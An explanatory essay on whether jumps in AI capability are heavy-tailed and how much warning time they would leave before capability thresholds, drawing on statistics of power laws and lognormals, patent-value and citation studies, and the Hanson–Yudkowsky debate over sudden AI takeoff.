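# Are jumps in AI capability heavy-tailed, and how much warning would they leave?

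## What a heavy tail is and why it matters for warning

Most new ideas in a technical field improve it slightly, but a few improve it a great deal. Economists have studied this unevenness for decades in the value of patents, the citations of scientific papers and the productivity of firms. It has also become a safety question in artificial intelligence (AI), because some developers and governments have said they will act when a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a *capability threshold*, and they rely on tests of successive models to tell when one is getting close.

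Whether testers see a dangerous ability coming depends on the size of the steps in AI progress. If AI improves through many small steps, testers see weaker versions of the ability before the dangerous one. If a few huge steps account for much of the progress, one release might go from well below the danger threshold to well past it. Testers can set an alarm somewhat below the threshold. The range between the alarm and the threshold is the *warning band*, and the time between the first model in the band and the first model past the threshold is the *warning time*. An advance can skip the band only if it is larger than the band's width, so the risk of getting no warning depends largely on how often advances of that size occur.

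### Innovations, jumps and two kinds of tail

*Innovation size* is how much one new idea or invention adds, in money, citations, efficiency or performance. A *jump* is the rise in the best measured capability from one record to the next. Dozens of innovations may contribute to a single jump, and a good innovation may not produce a jump.

Either quantity can have a heavy tail. *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, a statistical study of patents (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2007), uses the common definition, that the chance of a very large value declines more slowly than exponentially. Under an exponential distribution, each further unit of size cuts the remaining probability by the same factor, so extreme values soon become negligible. Human height has an even thinner tail. Even exceptionally tall or short adult men are within about a factor of two of the mean (Clauset, Shalizi and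 Newman, 2007, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*). By contrast, the average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, and the largest had about eight million.

Two families of heavy-tailed distribution come up again and again in work on innovation. A *lognormal* is a distribution whose logarithm follows the bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply together, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, sets how spread out it is. Its mean and variance are finite for every σ. Under a *power law*, the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x, at least above some minimum x_min:

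P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

The *tail exponent* α determines how fast the tail falls, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Many papers, including one by Clauset and colleagues, instead use α for the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one. An α of 2.5 in those papers is a tail exponent of 1.5.

Power laws and lognormals differ in how likely a step that is already large is to be much larger. Under a power law with α = 1.5, about 3% of the steps that exceed any given size also exceed ten times that size. Under a lognormal with median 1 and σ = 2, that share falls as the steps get larger. About 25% of steps larger than 1 are larger than 10, about 9% of those are larger than 100, under 3% of those are larger than 1,000, and under 1% of those are larger than 10,000. Each tenfold widening of a warning band therefore removes a growing share of the remaining jumps that could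 clear it if the distribution is lognormal, but the same share each time if it is a power law.

A power law with α at or below 2 has infinite variance, so "within two standard deviations" has no meaning. With α at or below 1, the mean is infinite too. Any real sample still has a finite average, but Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that this average varies widely from one sample to the next, because occasionally a single enormous value outweighs the rest. The average of the steps so far is then a poor guide to the average of the next batch. Newman estimates that the sizes of wars and solar flares behave this way, and Silverberg and Verspagen raise the same possibility for the monetary value of patents.

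The largest value also grows with the number of draws n, roughly as n^(1/α). With α = 3, taking ten times as many draws about doubles the largest value. With α = 1.5 it increases the largest value by a factor of 4.6, and with α = 1 by a factor of ten. If the tail is that heavy, researchers who work faster and try many more ideas should expect their biggest success to be much larger than any the field has had before.

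Whether jumps in AI capability are heavy-tailed depends on the scale used to measure them, so a claim that they are means little unless the scale is specified. If a quantity follows a power law, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, which does not count as heavy-tailed. If a quantity is lognormal, its logarithm follows a normal distribution, which is not heavy-tailed either. Jumps in the length of task that a model can complete might therefore look heavy-tailed when measured in hours but not in doublings. A percentage score cannot have a heavy tail, because it cannot exceed 100.

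### How much of the total the largest steps hold

*Lumpiness* is the share of total progress that comes from the few largest steps. For a power law with α above 1, Newman derives the share that belongs to the top fraction p of draws. In terms of the tail exponent it is

share = p^(1−1/α)

When α = 3, the largest 1% of steps (p = 0.01) hold about 5% of the total, because the power is 2/3 and 0.01^(2/3) ≈ 0.046. When α = 1.5, the power is 1/3 and their share is about 22%. As α falls towards 1, the power approaches zero and their share approaches 100%.

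*Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology* (Inoue, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) derives the matching curve for the lognormal. The share of the total that comes from the top fraction p is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of σ − z, where z is the point with a fraction p of the area to its right. For the top 1%, z is 2.33, so the share is about 9% when σ = 1 (the area to the left of −1.33) and about 37% when σ = 2 (the area to the left of −0.33). The same two formulas give the shares for smaller top fractions.

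| Distribution of step sizes | Share held by the largest 1% | Largest 1 in 10,000 | Largest 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 3 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 0.3% | 0.009% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 4% | 0.3% |

The largest 1% of steps make up a larger share of total progress under the lognormal with σ = 2 than under the power law with α = 1.5. For the largest one in ten thousand steps, the shares are about equal, and for the largest one in a million, the power law's share is more than three times the lognormal's. So the top-1% share, which is easy to compute from a dataset, measures how lumpy progress has been but does not identify the tail. This is a problem for warning because the tail governs the jumps that nobody has seen yet.

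### How statisticians estimate a tail

The oldest way to check for a power law is to plot how many values exceed each size on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. The method dates back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the nineteenth century. But when Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three plots looked roughly straight. Estimating the slope by ordinary regression is also unreliable. In a test by the same researchers on 10,000 artificial values with a true tail exponent of 1.5, regression on a plain histogram returned 0.39, with a stated error of only 0.05. Anyone who trusted that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the mean was infinite.

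A better method is maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For a power law the answer is a short formula, the Hill estimator:

α̂ = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

The sum runs over the n values above the cut-off x_min. The method takes the logarithm of each value's ratio to the cut-off, averages these logarithms and inverts the average. An average of 2/3 gives α = 1.5. On the same artificial data, the method gave 1.50, with an error of 0.02.

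The estimate is much less precise with little data. The standard error is about α/√n, so with α = 1.5 and 20 large values, the 95% range is roughly 0.8 to 2.2, and the tail could have anything from an infinite mean to a finite variance. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values as a rule of thumb. They also warn that setting the cut-off, x_min, too low includes ordinary steps in the tail, while setting it too high leaves very little data. They recommend choosing the cut-off where the fitted power law is closest to the data. This worked well with about 1,000 values above the cut-off in a test they designed to be hard.

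The Hill estimator returns an exponent for any data, so a separate test is needed to check whether a power law fits. Clauset and colleagues generate many artificial datasets from the fitted power law and measure how far each one is from its own best fit. They reject the power law if one in ten or fewer are as far from their best fit as the real data are. They then compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. They take the logarithm of the ratio of the data's likelihoods under the best fit of each, and use a method from Quang Vuong to judge whether the result is further from zero than chance would explain. The result can favour either distribution or be inconclusive.

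Data often can't show whether a tail is a power law or a lognormal. Clauset and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to tell the difference between log-normal and power-law behavior". In their tests, artificial lognormal and exponential samples of 100 values or fewer passed on average as power laws. They also tried 24 real datasets, from earthquakes to book sales. A power law was a plausible fit for 17 of them, but comparing the two forms ruled out the lognormal for only one, the sizes of web downloads. Even citation counts for more than 400,000 papers didn't rule out either form.

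The reason is partly geometric. On logarithmic axes, the density of a lognormal is a parabola whose curvature shrinks as 1/σ², so a widely spread lognormal is nearly straight over one or two powers of ten. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) tests a classifier from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, on artificial lognormal samples. The classifier misclassified some of them as power laws when σ was 1, and the vast majority when σ was 1.3. For one lognormal with σ = 2 and a median of about 7, it would give the right answer only after an analyst discarded every value below 17 million.

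Large samples help the likelihood comparison. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) re-examines the distances that people travel, which earlier studies had described with a power law. Vuong's test favoured the lognormal at 1,000 observations, and overwhelmingly so at two million. The paper also found that mixing people with different habits makes the combined tail look more like a power law than its parts do. The tails of 53% of individual travellers failed the power-law test, compared with only 17% of equally large samples pooled across travellers. Pooled AI data could mislead in the same way, because a list of records from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) is also a mixture.

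The choice between the curves matters because they disagree about rare events. A power law with an α of about 1.07 matches the earlier lognormal (median 1, σ = 2) on the probability of exceeding 10 and of exceeding 100. But its probability of exceeding 1,000 is about three times the lognormal's, and its probability of exceeding 10,000 is nearly forty times as high. Clauset and colleagues make the same point about major earthquakes and meteor impacts, where curves that the available data cannot distinguish can lead to enormously different conclusions about the far tail. Large jumps in AI capability are few, so the evidence may well establish a heavy tail without settling which kind. Anyone estimating a warning time would then have to calculate it with both curves.

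### How the question entered the AI debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the question into AI safety in late 2008. In a long exchange of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), they debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson held that effective tools need thousands of small insights besides a few key ones. Yudkowsky, in *Hard Takeoff*, expected sudden leaps, for instance when a last missing component turns a mediocre design into a powerful one. Hanson explained how this affects warning in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that if AI arrives in a single lump, two centuries away on average, it has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving each year, and people have to prepare well ahead. If it arrives through many small steps,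 the total time varies little, perhaps by 10% either way, and people can wait for clearer signs.

Hanson's word "lumpy" has since been used to mean several things. Hanson's later post *How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks, which are jobs too broad to split efficiently among specialised systems. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* objects that nobody has said how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy. It also describes a case in which small insights accumulate with little visible effect until they cross a threshold and capability jumps. In that case, capability would jump even though innovation sizes had a thin tail.

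Evidence about inventions therefore cannot substitute for evidence about AI systems, and the problem divides into three questions. How unequal are individual innovations? How large are the jumps in measured capability that they produce together? How much warning time would those jumps leave, given the width of the warning band and how often new records appear?

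## How the value of inventions is distributed: evidence from patents

Patents are one of the largest records of individual inventions, covering millions over more than a century. They don't include the value of each invention, so economists infer it from the behaviour of owners, investors and later inventors. The method they choose affects how heavy the tail of the value distribution looks.

### Five ways to put a value on a patent

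Some researchers estimate the value of patents by asking their owners. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, used a survey of people and firms with German patents filed in 1977. The survey asked owners for the lowest price at which they would have sold each patent if they had known from the start how profitable it would be. Owners chose from five ranges, from under DM 40,000 to over DM 5 million, according to *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* (Vigil and Zhang, 2022), a review of valuation methods for patent lawsuits. Such answers are subjective and depend on the wording of the question.

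Licence income is money actually received, but only for inventions that someone licensed and only in the years the data cover. Scherer and Harhoff used royalties from 118 bundles of patents that Harvard University licensed out, and from inventions at six other American research universities.

Researchers can use renewal fees to study all of a country's patents. An owner has to pay a fee that usually rises over time to keep a patent in force, and a rational owner pays only if the patent is likely to earn more than the fee. But a patent that seemed worth slightly more than the last fee has the same renewal record as one worth a billion dollars. Researchers therefore have to assume how value is distributed among the most valuable patents, which make up the tail.

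Citations from later patents reflect technical influence more than monetary value. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1999) compared citations with owners' estimates of value for 964 inventions. More valuable inventions attracted more citations, but with considerable noise, according to an earlier version of the study (1997).

The fifth method uses the stock market. If a company's share price rises when it receives a patent, part of the rise may reflect what investors think the patent is worth. This method has produced the largest datasets.

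### How much of the value goes to the top tenth

Scherer and Harhoff compared eight datasets on inventions from companies and universities. The top 10% of inventions accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total returns, depending on the dataset. Vigil and Zhang give the share for several of these datasets: 84% for the German patents, 81 to 85% for related American patents, 84% for the Harvard royalties and about 92% for the six other universities.

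Estimates based on renewal fees generally suggest less inequality than surveys do. In the studies that Vigil and Zhang review, the top 10% of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany, for patents from the 1950s to the 1970s. For about 70,000 American patents issued in 1986, the share was 70%. The two German figures, 84% from the survey and 47% from renewals, cover different years, but the gap is so wide that method probably explains much of it.

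By the formulas for lumpiness, these shares fit either a lognormal or a power law. A top-10% share of 48% matches a lognormal with σ of about 1.2 or a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.5. A share of 93% matches a lognormal with σ of about 2.8 or a power law with an exponent barely above 1.

Whichever curve is right, Scherer and Harhoff advise governments to back many projects and to judge a programme by its few big successes, not by how many projects fail. They found returns so uneven that substantial uncertainty remained even across large numbers of projects. With thin tails, backing enough projects would make the total return predictable.

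### Lognormal or power law?

Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, tested the shape of the tail directly. They used owners' estimates of the value of German patents from 1977 that had been kept in force for the full term, which excluded most of the worthless ones. A lognormal fitted the estimates better than a pure power law (Pareto) distribution or the Singh-Maddala distribution, a more flexible curve whose upper tail is also a power law.

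Silverberg and Verspagen reached a different conclusion from a wider range of data. They used three sets of citation counts, two large ones from the European and US patent offices and a small one for CT scanner patents compiled by the economist Manuel Trajtenberg. They also used two sets of patent owners' valuations, from the Netherlands and the UK, and one set of licence revenues from Harvard. They applied the Hill estimator to the citations and the Harvard revenues, with a statistical rule to choose where the tail begins. The Dutch and British valuations were grouped into ranges, so they used a version of maximum likelihood for grouped data and tried several starting points for the tail.

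The distributions as a whole looked lognormal, but Silverberg and Verspagen argue that the tails are fatter. Their estimates of the tail exponent fall into two groups:

| Type of data | Datasets | Tail exponent α | If the tail is a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | European patents, US patents, CT scanners | 3 to 5 | Finite mean and variance |
| Financial returns | Dutch survey, UK survey, Harvard licences | 0.6 to 1 | Infinite variance and infinite mean |

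US patent citations had a significantly heavier tail than European ones, and both tail exponents stayed roughly constant over time. In the 2004 version of the paper, Silverberg and Verspagen put the tail exponent for financial returns at about 0.7.

The gap between the two groups greatly affects how often we should expect extreme values. With an exponent between 0.6 and 1, about 10 to 25% of the inventions above any large value are worth at least ten times that value. With an exponent between 3 and 5, the proportion is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Someone who used financial returns as a guide to AI progress would therefore expect jumps ten times the size of an already large one fairly often, while someone who used citations would hardly ever expect them.

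The German result and the estimates by Silverberg and Verspagen may conflict less than they seem to. Sanditov (2005), reviewing the dispute in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, points out that Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel counted every patent worth over DM 23,000 as part of the tail. The top range in the owners' survey began at more than 200 times that amount. Silverberg and Verspagen argue that a power law fits better once the tail's starting point is chosen correctly.

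But a low exponent can also come from a lognormal. Vigil and Zhang fit a lognormal with σ = 2.12 to one group of French electronics patents. In a large sample from that distribution, the Hill estimator would give an exponent of about 1.0 for the top 10% of patents, 1.4 for the top 1% and 1.7 for the top 0.1%. With a true power law, the exponent would be roughly the same at each cut-off. So an exponent near 1 is weak evidence for an infinite mean unless it stays steady as the cut-off rises. This is hard to check in a dataset as small as the 118 Harvard bundles, because very few observations remain at a high cut-off. In *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018), a power law fitted to the tail of lognormal citation counts clearly diverged from the counts only at the last few points.

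The evidence for a power law in the upper tail is somewhat stronger for patent citations. *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks*, a study of the network of US patent citations in 2004, found that the best fit was a curve that flattens for patents with few citations and becomes a power law for patents with many. Neither an exponential nor a simple power law fit the whole distribution. This is consistent with Silverberg and Verspagen's finding that the tail differs from the rest of the distribution.

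Such a difference could arise if the data mix two kinds of innovation. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin, 2025) studies co-invention, the further inventing that firms do to put a new technology to use. Incremental co-invention was widespread. Success with novel co-invention was rare and difficult, but it produced the largest values and most of the total value, and the value distributions of the two kinds lay far apart. If AI research is a similar mixture, a long run of incremental improvements would be little help in estimating the size of the rare novel ones.

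Patents therefore give strong evidence that innovation sizes have a heavy tail, and reasonable evidence that a lognormal distribution describes all but the very largest. It is still unclear whether the very largest follow a power law, especially for financial value, where the samples are small.

### Estimates from stock prices

A larger sample might settle the matter. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) covers 1.8 million US patents from 1926 to 2010. The researchers took each company's stock return from Tuesday, when the US patent office issues patents, to Thursday, and subtracted the market's return. Most of what remains is due to unrelated news. They estimate that patents explain only about 1.5% of the variation in returns over those days.

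To separate the patent's effect from the noise, the researchers assume that the effect follows the positive half of a bell curve and that the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. They then calculate the most reasonable estimate of the effect, given the return they observed, and convert it into dollars:

patent value = (1 / 0.44) × (estimated effect on the stock × company's market value) / number of patents the company received that day

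The factor of 1/0.44 corrects for what investors already expected. About 56% of applications succeed, so the share price should include 56% of a patent's value before the grant, and the grant adds only the remaining 44%.

In 1982 dollars, the median patent was worth $3.2 million and the mean was $10.4 million. The 90th percentile was $22 million and the 99th was $121 million. A lognormal with the same median and σ = 1.5 comes close, with a mean of $9.9 million, a 90th percentile of $22 million and a 99th of $105 million. So a lognormal describes these estimates well up to the top 1%, but the two curves diverge most beyond that point.

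The size of the sample doesn't solve this problem, because the method shapes the tail. The half bell curve is thin-tailed, so the method assumes that extreme effects are very rare for any one company in a given year. Kogan and colleagues also tried other curves, including the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and their estimates of the effect correlated with the originals at 84 to 89%. But two sets of estimates can correlate well and still differ in their largest few values.

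*Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) identifies a further bias. It shows mathematically that these estimates have the right average but vary less than the true values, so the method undervalues the most valuable patents and overvalues the least valuable. Sharing a day's total equally between all the patents a company receives that day also hides differences between them. The real tail is therefore probably heavier than the one in the data, though this doesn't show by how much.

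Much of the inequality in the dollar figures comes from differences in company size rather than differences between inventions. The estimated effect at the 99th percentile is only about four times the median when measured as a share of the company's market value, but 38 times the median in dollars. Similarly, Kogan and colleagues found in a regression that citations, together with the patent's field and year, explained about 20% of the variation in (logarithmic) dollar values, and that adding company size raised this to 71%. This is partly because the formula multiplies by market value and the filter shrinks most stock reactions towards similar small numbers. The dollar figures are therefore poor evidence of how much the inventions themselves differ.

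### Do electronics and computing differ from other fields?

Data on inventions in general would be less relevant to AI if advances in computing were much more or much less uneven than advances in other fields. Robin Hanson has suggested comparing fields as a more direct test of whether AI is unusually lumpy. Vigil and Zhang made a similar comparison of four fields, using three methods. They used an updated version of the stock-market data, which covers 2.8 million patents up to 2019, and adjusted citation counts for each patent's age and field.

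| Share of total held by the top 10% | Pharmaceuticals | Chemicals | Mechanical | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal fees (France, 1969–1982) | 55% | 61% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Stock prices (US, 1926–2019) | 57% | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Citations (US, 1976–2006) | 45% | 45% | 35% | 42% |

In the renewal data, value appears to be much more unevenly distributed in electronics than in pharmaceuticals or chemicals. But the difference almost disappears in the stock-market data, and on citations electronics is slightly less uneven than either. The renewal figures also depend on a lognormal that Vigil and Zhang fitted through the 95th and 99th percentiles from an earlier study. Another renewal study in their review, of European applications from 1980 to 1985, found nearly identical shares for pharmaceuticals (85%) and electronics (86%). The results for mechanical patents vary even more between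 measures, from much more uneven than chemicals on renewals to much less uneven on the other two.

So the evidence does not consistently show that electronics is lumpier than other fields. Vigil and Zhang found that narrower classes within electronics had much the same distribution as the whole field, and that in all four fields the shares changed only modestly between patents from before and after 2000. This makes it a little more plausible that the general pattern also holds in computing. But their electronics category is the classification's section on electricity, which covers semiconductors and telecommunications, while most computing and AI patents come under physics. Applying Hanson's test to AI patents would require a separate comparison.

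### From the value of a patent to the size of an advance

The monetary value of an invention measures how much its owner gains, whereas the relevant quantity for AI safety is how much the invention adds to what a system can do. Kogan and colleagues give the example of a patent that IBM received in 2001 for a system to reserve a place in the queue for an aircraft toilet. It received 21 citations, more than about 80% of patents from that year, yet IBM's stock price barely moved and the company later let the patent lapse. A minor technical step can also be worth a lot of money because it keeps competitors out. Arora and colleagues add that most methods cannot separate the value of an invention from the value of its legal protection.

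An invention's value also scales with the size of its market. When Amazon received a patent in 2001 for recommending products based on customers' shopping carts, its stock rose 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its market value. The same software would have been worth far less to a small shop. Differences in market size alone could give the value of inventions a very heavy tail. Suppose value equals technical size times market size, and the two are independent. If technical size has a tail exponent of 4 and market size an exponent of 0.8, value has an exponent of 0.8, because the heavier tail dominates. Exponents of 0.6 to 1 for financial returns are therefore compatible with much thinner tails for technical advances.

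Citation counts don't depend on market outcomes, but they are distorted in another way. Sanditov models a process in which the probability that a patent receives each new citation depends on how many it already has. Inventors build on what others have built on, so early citations lead to more citations. The model fits the distribution of US and European patent citations well. If it is right, one patent can end up with a hundred times as many citations as another without having been a hundred times the advance when it appeared. The initial advance matters more for warning time, because people have time to notice a technique that becomes important through years of further work.

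*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) rates patents by their text rather than by money or citations. A patent counts as significant if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. This measure predicts future citations and correlates strongly with market value, so both seem to capture something about technical importance. But text similarity has no natural unit, so the score is better at identifying the leading patents than at showing how many times more significant they were than the rest.

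Patent data also leave out advances that nobody patented. A company may prefer secrecy, and researchers may publish an idea without seeking protection, as AI researchers have often done. These omissions could make the tail look heavier or lighter than it is. Many tiny improvements are not worth the cost of an application, so real progress may include many more small steps than the data show. Some of the most important ideas are also missing, because they are too abstract to patent or their inventors gave them away.

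Even for patented technology, a patent rarely corresponds to a single step of progress. Companies often cover one product with several patents, which divides a large advance into smaller pieces and makes the tail look thinner. Many inventions are also worth little until others exist. Sanditov cites Silverberg and Verspagen's example of the bicycle, whose boom in the 1890s depended on pneumatic tyres, ball bearings and the precision grinding machines that made the bearings possible. Much of the benefit arrived only once all of these were available, and there is no obvious way to divide it among them.

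## What citation counts say about the size of scientific advances

Researchers publish many advances that nobody patents, including much of the work behind modern AI. Citation counts roughly measure how much other researchers have used each paper, and are available for millions of papers across all of science. We should therefore be able to use them to check whether advances in AI are more unequal in size than advances in other fields.

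### One curve for many fields

Raw citation counts differ greatly between fields. A paper from 1999 was about 50 times more likely to have 100 citations in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) found that dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year removes most of this difference. On this scale, an aerospace paper with 20 citations scores 3.5, which is higher than the 2.6 for a developmental biology paper with 100 citations.

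Their sample covered papers from 1999 in 14 fields, and papers from 1990 and 2004 in three of those fields. After the correction, all the distributions fell on nearly the same curve, a lognormal with σ² = 1.3 (σ ≈ 1.14). When the researchers fitted each field separately, σ² ranged from 1.0 to 1.8. Cybernetics, the only computing field, had a σ² of 1.3, though it had just 704 papers. By the formula for lognormal shares, the top 1% of papers on the common curve receive about 12% of all citations, and the top 10% about 44%.

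Later work found that fields are less alike than this. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, studied about 750,000 papers from 1999 in 184 fields. They calculated what share of each field's papers ranked in the top 10% of all papers on the corrected scale. If every field followed the same curve, about 13 fields would have had a share below 9% or above 11% by chance, but 55 did. The shares ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. Fields with high or low shares in 1999 tended to have similarly high or low shares in 1994, so chance explains only part of the variation.

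Much of the disagreement comes from papers with no citations, which Radicchi and colleagues left out. When Waltman and colleagues left them out too, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the 9–11% range, compared with about 14 expected by chance. So the common curve is a good approximation for cited papers.

The similarity between fields' citation distributions is less reliable for the most cited papers, which matter most for estimating how often very large advances occur. *The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates* (Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues, 2010) examined 3.7 million articles from 1998 to 2002, counting citations over five years. The overall shapes were strikingly similar across sub-fields, but according to the journal version, the similarity partly breaks down within the upper and lower tails. Crystallography had the smallest proportion of papers in Waltman's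 top 10%, yet in the data of Albarrán and colleagues, the standard deviation of its citation counts was 6.1 times the mean, the highest ratio of any sub-field, probably because a handful of papers had enormous citation counts.

### Is there a power law at the top?

Albarrán and colleagues tested the upper tails with the methods of Clauset and colleagues and found a power law plausible in 140 of the 219 sub-fields. In those sub-fields, the power law covered only about 2% of the articles on average, and these articles received 13.5% of the citations. The median tail exponent was 2.72, and only four sub-fields had an exponent below 2, where the variance becomes infinite.

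Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, ran similar tests on 2.2 million articles from another database, Scopus, and rejected the power law in 13 of 27 broad fields. In most of these 13, the number of papers fell faster at high citation counts than a power law predicts. In the other 14, the tail exponent was between 2.2 and 3.7, but the tests usually couldn't distinguish the power law from alternatives such as the lognormal. Brzezinski rejected the power law for computer science, whereas Albarrán and colleagues found it plausible there, with an exponent of about 2.1, so the answer may depend on which journals a database covers.

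Both studies pooled papers from five years, and mixing different groups can make a tail look more like a power law. *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years* (Thelwall and Wilson, 2015) avoided this by fitting 20 subjects separately, using only papers from 2004. It concluded that a pure power law was unsuitable. A lognormal fitted some subjects best, and a "hooked" power law, which flattens out for papers with few citations, fitted others best.

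Citation data therefore supports a lognormal for most papers, but the form of the extreme tail is uncertain. If the tail is a power law, it is much thinner than the one Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for financial returns from patents. With exponents between 2.2 and 3.7, about 0.02 to 0.6% of the papers above any high citation count also exceed ten times that count. The equivalent share for financial returns is 10 to 25%.

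### Hanson's test

In a March 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI is unusual. Eliezer Yudkowsky had used AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed earlier Go programs without learning from human games, as evidence for sudden leaps. Hanson replied that one large advance should barely change estimates of the distribution of advance sizes, just as one large earthquake shouldn't change estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

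Citations make it possible to study many advances at once. Hanson reasoned that larger advances attract more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually unequal citations. He thought there should be enough papers to detect this even if progress had been unusually lumpy only in machine learning, and only in the previous five years. He didn't expect citations to be much more unequal in machine learning than in most other fields.

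In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson added that citations are "not that lumpy" in any field, because the few most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of the total. Whether this is true depends on how many papers count as "few". On the common curve, the top 1 in 10,000 papers receive only about 0.5% of citations, so a handful of papers does not dominate the citations in any field. But Albarrán and colleagues found that the top 9 to 10% receive about 44%, while the 70% of papers with below-average counts receive only about 22%.

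Citations can be even more uneven within individual careers. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) reports that, among the papers of world-leading scientists, the top 1% received 30% of the citations and the top 10% received 71%. These scientists are famous partly because of a few exceptional papers, so the figures probably overstate the inequality in a typical career.

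### Citation inequality in AI

The data of Albarrán and colleagues include an artificial intelligence sub-field with 23,740 articles from before deep learning took off in 2012. Its citation counts look fairly ordinary. About 70% of its articles had below-average counts, compared with 69% in a typical sub-field. Its tail was somewhat heavier than usual, with an exponent of 2.33 against the median of 2.72. If both tails are power laws, an AI paper above the cut-off was more than twice as likely to exceed ten times the cut-off as such a paper in the median sub-field.

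The 372 most cited AI articles, 1.6% of the total, held 20% of the citations. About a third of the AI articles had no citations, so these 372 were 2.4% of those with at least one. Their share is close to that on the common curve, where the top 2.4% hold 20%. However, the AI articles are all from journals, and AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers later years, using 7.2 million computer-science papers. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper receives them all. The coefficient for citations received in each calendar year stayed near 0.60 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to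 a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

To show how large this rise is, the table converts each Gini coefficient into shares of citations, assuming a lognormal.

| Citations | Gini coefficient | Share held by top 1% | Share held by top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common curve of Radicchi and colleagues | 0.58 | 12% | 44% |
| Computer science before the rise | 0.60 | 13% | 46% |
| Computer science at its peak | 0.69 | 19% | 56% |

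The peak is higher than the Gini coefficient for the common curve and for anesthesiology, the most unequal field that Radicchi and colleagues fitted, whose σ² of 1.8 implies a coefficient of about 0.66. At first sight this counts against Hanson's prediction. Most of the rise came after his post, so anyone who ran the test in 2018 would have missed it.

But the comparison is loose. Radicchi and colleagues compared papers published in the same year, whereas Lu and colleagues counted the citations that papers of all ages received in a given year. Their figures also cover all of computer science, and AI's share of its papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. If AI papers receive more citations on average, this growth could affect inequality across computer science even if inequality within AI stayed the same. Without the same measure for other fields, it is also unclear whether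 computer science was unusual.

The rise may also have little to do with the size of advances. Lu and colleagues interpret it as a narrowing of attention. The keywords in abstracts became more concentrated at the same time, and 54% of researchers' moves between AI, systems and theory ended in AI. When more people work on a topic, its leading papers gain citations even if they are not larger advances. The timing fits this explanation better than a simple link to breakthroughs. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was a major advance, but citation inequality began to climb only five years later. Records from before 2012 are too incomplete to show whether anything changed that year.

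*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compares citations to AI and non-AI papers in several fields. The top 20% of AI papers received about 80% of the citations, and inequality was higher than among non-AI papers in every field examined. But these papers used AI as a tool in other sciences, so they show little about advances in AI itself.

No one appears to have tested Hanson's prediction cleanly. A clean test would compare machine-learning papers from a single year with papers from other fields in that year, include conference papers, and treat uncited papers the same way in every field. It would also avoid very recent papers. Waltman and colleagues found that fields differ much more when citations accumulate for only three years than for ten, so machine learning could look unusual just because the papers were recent.

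### Do citations measure the size of an advance?

Even a clean test would be hard to interpret if citations are a poor measure of an advance's size. They may be, because work that is already highly cited tends to attract more citations, as in Sanditov's model for patents. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price called this "cumulative advantage" and showed that it could produce a power law. If this process operates in every field, it could also make citation curves look alike across fields whose advances differ.

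Hanson doesn't directly answer this objection in his post, but he quotes a review in *Science* describing a model in which a paper's chance of a new citation depends on its past citations, its age and a "fitness" value for its appeal to other researchers. In such a model, a paper's quality still matters, though feedback from past citations distorts its citation count.

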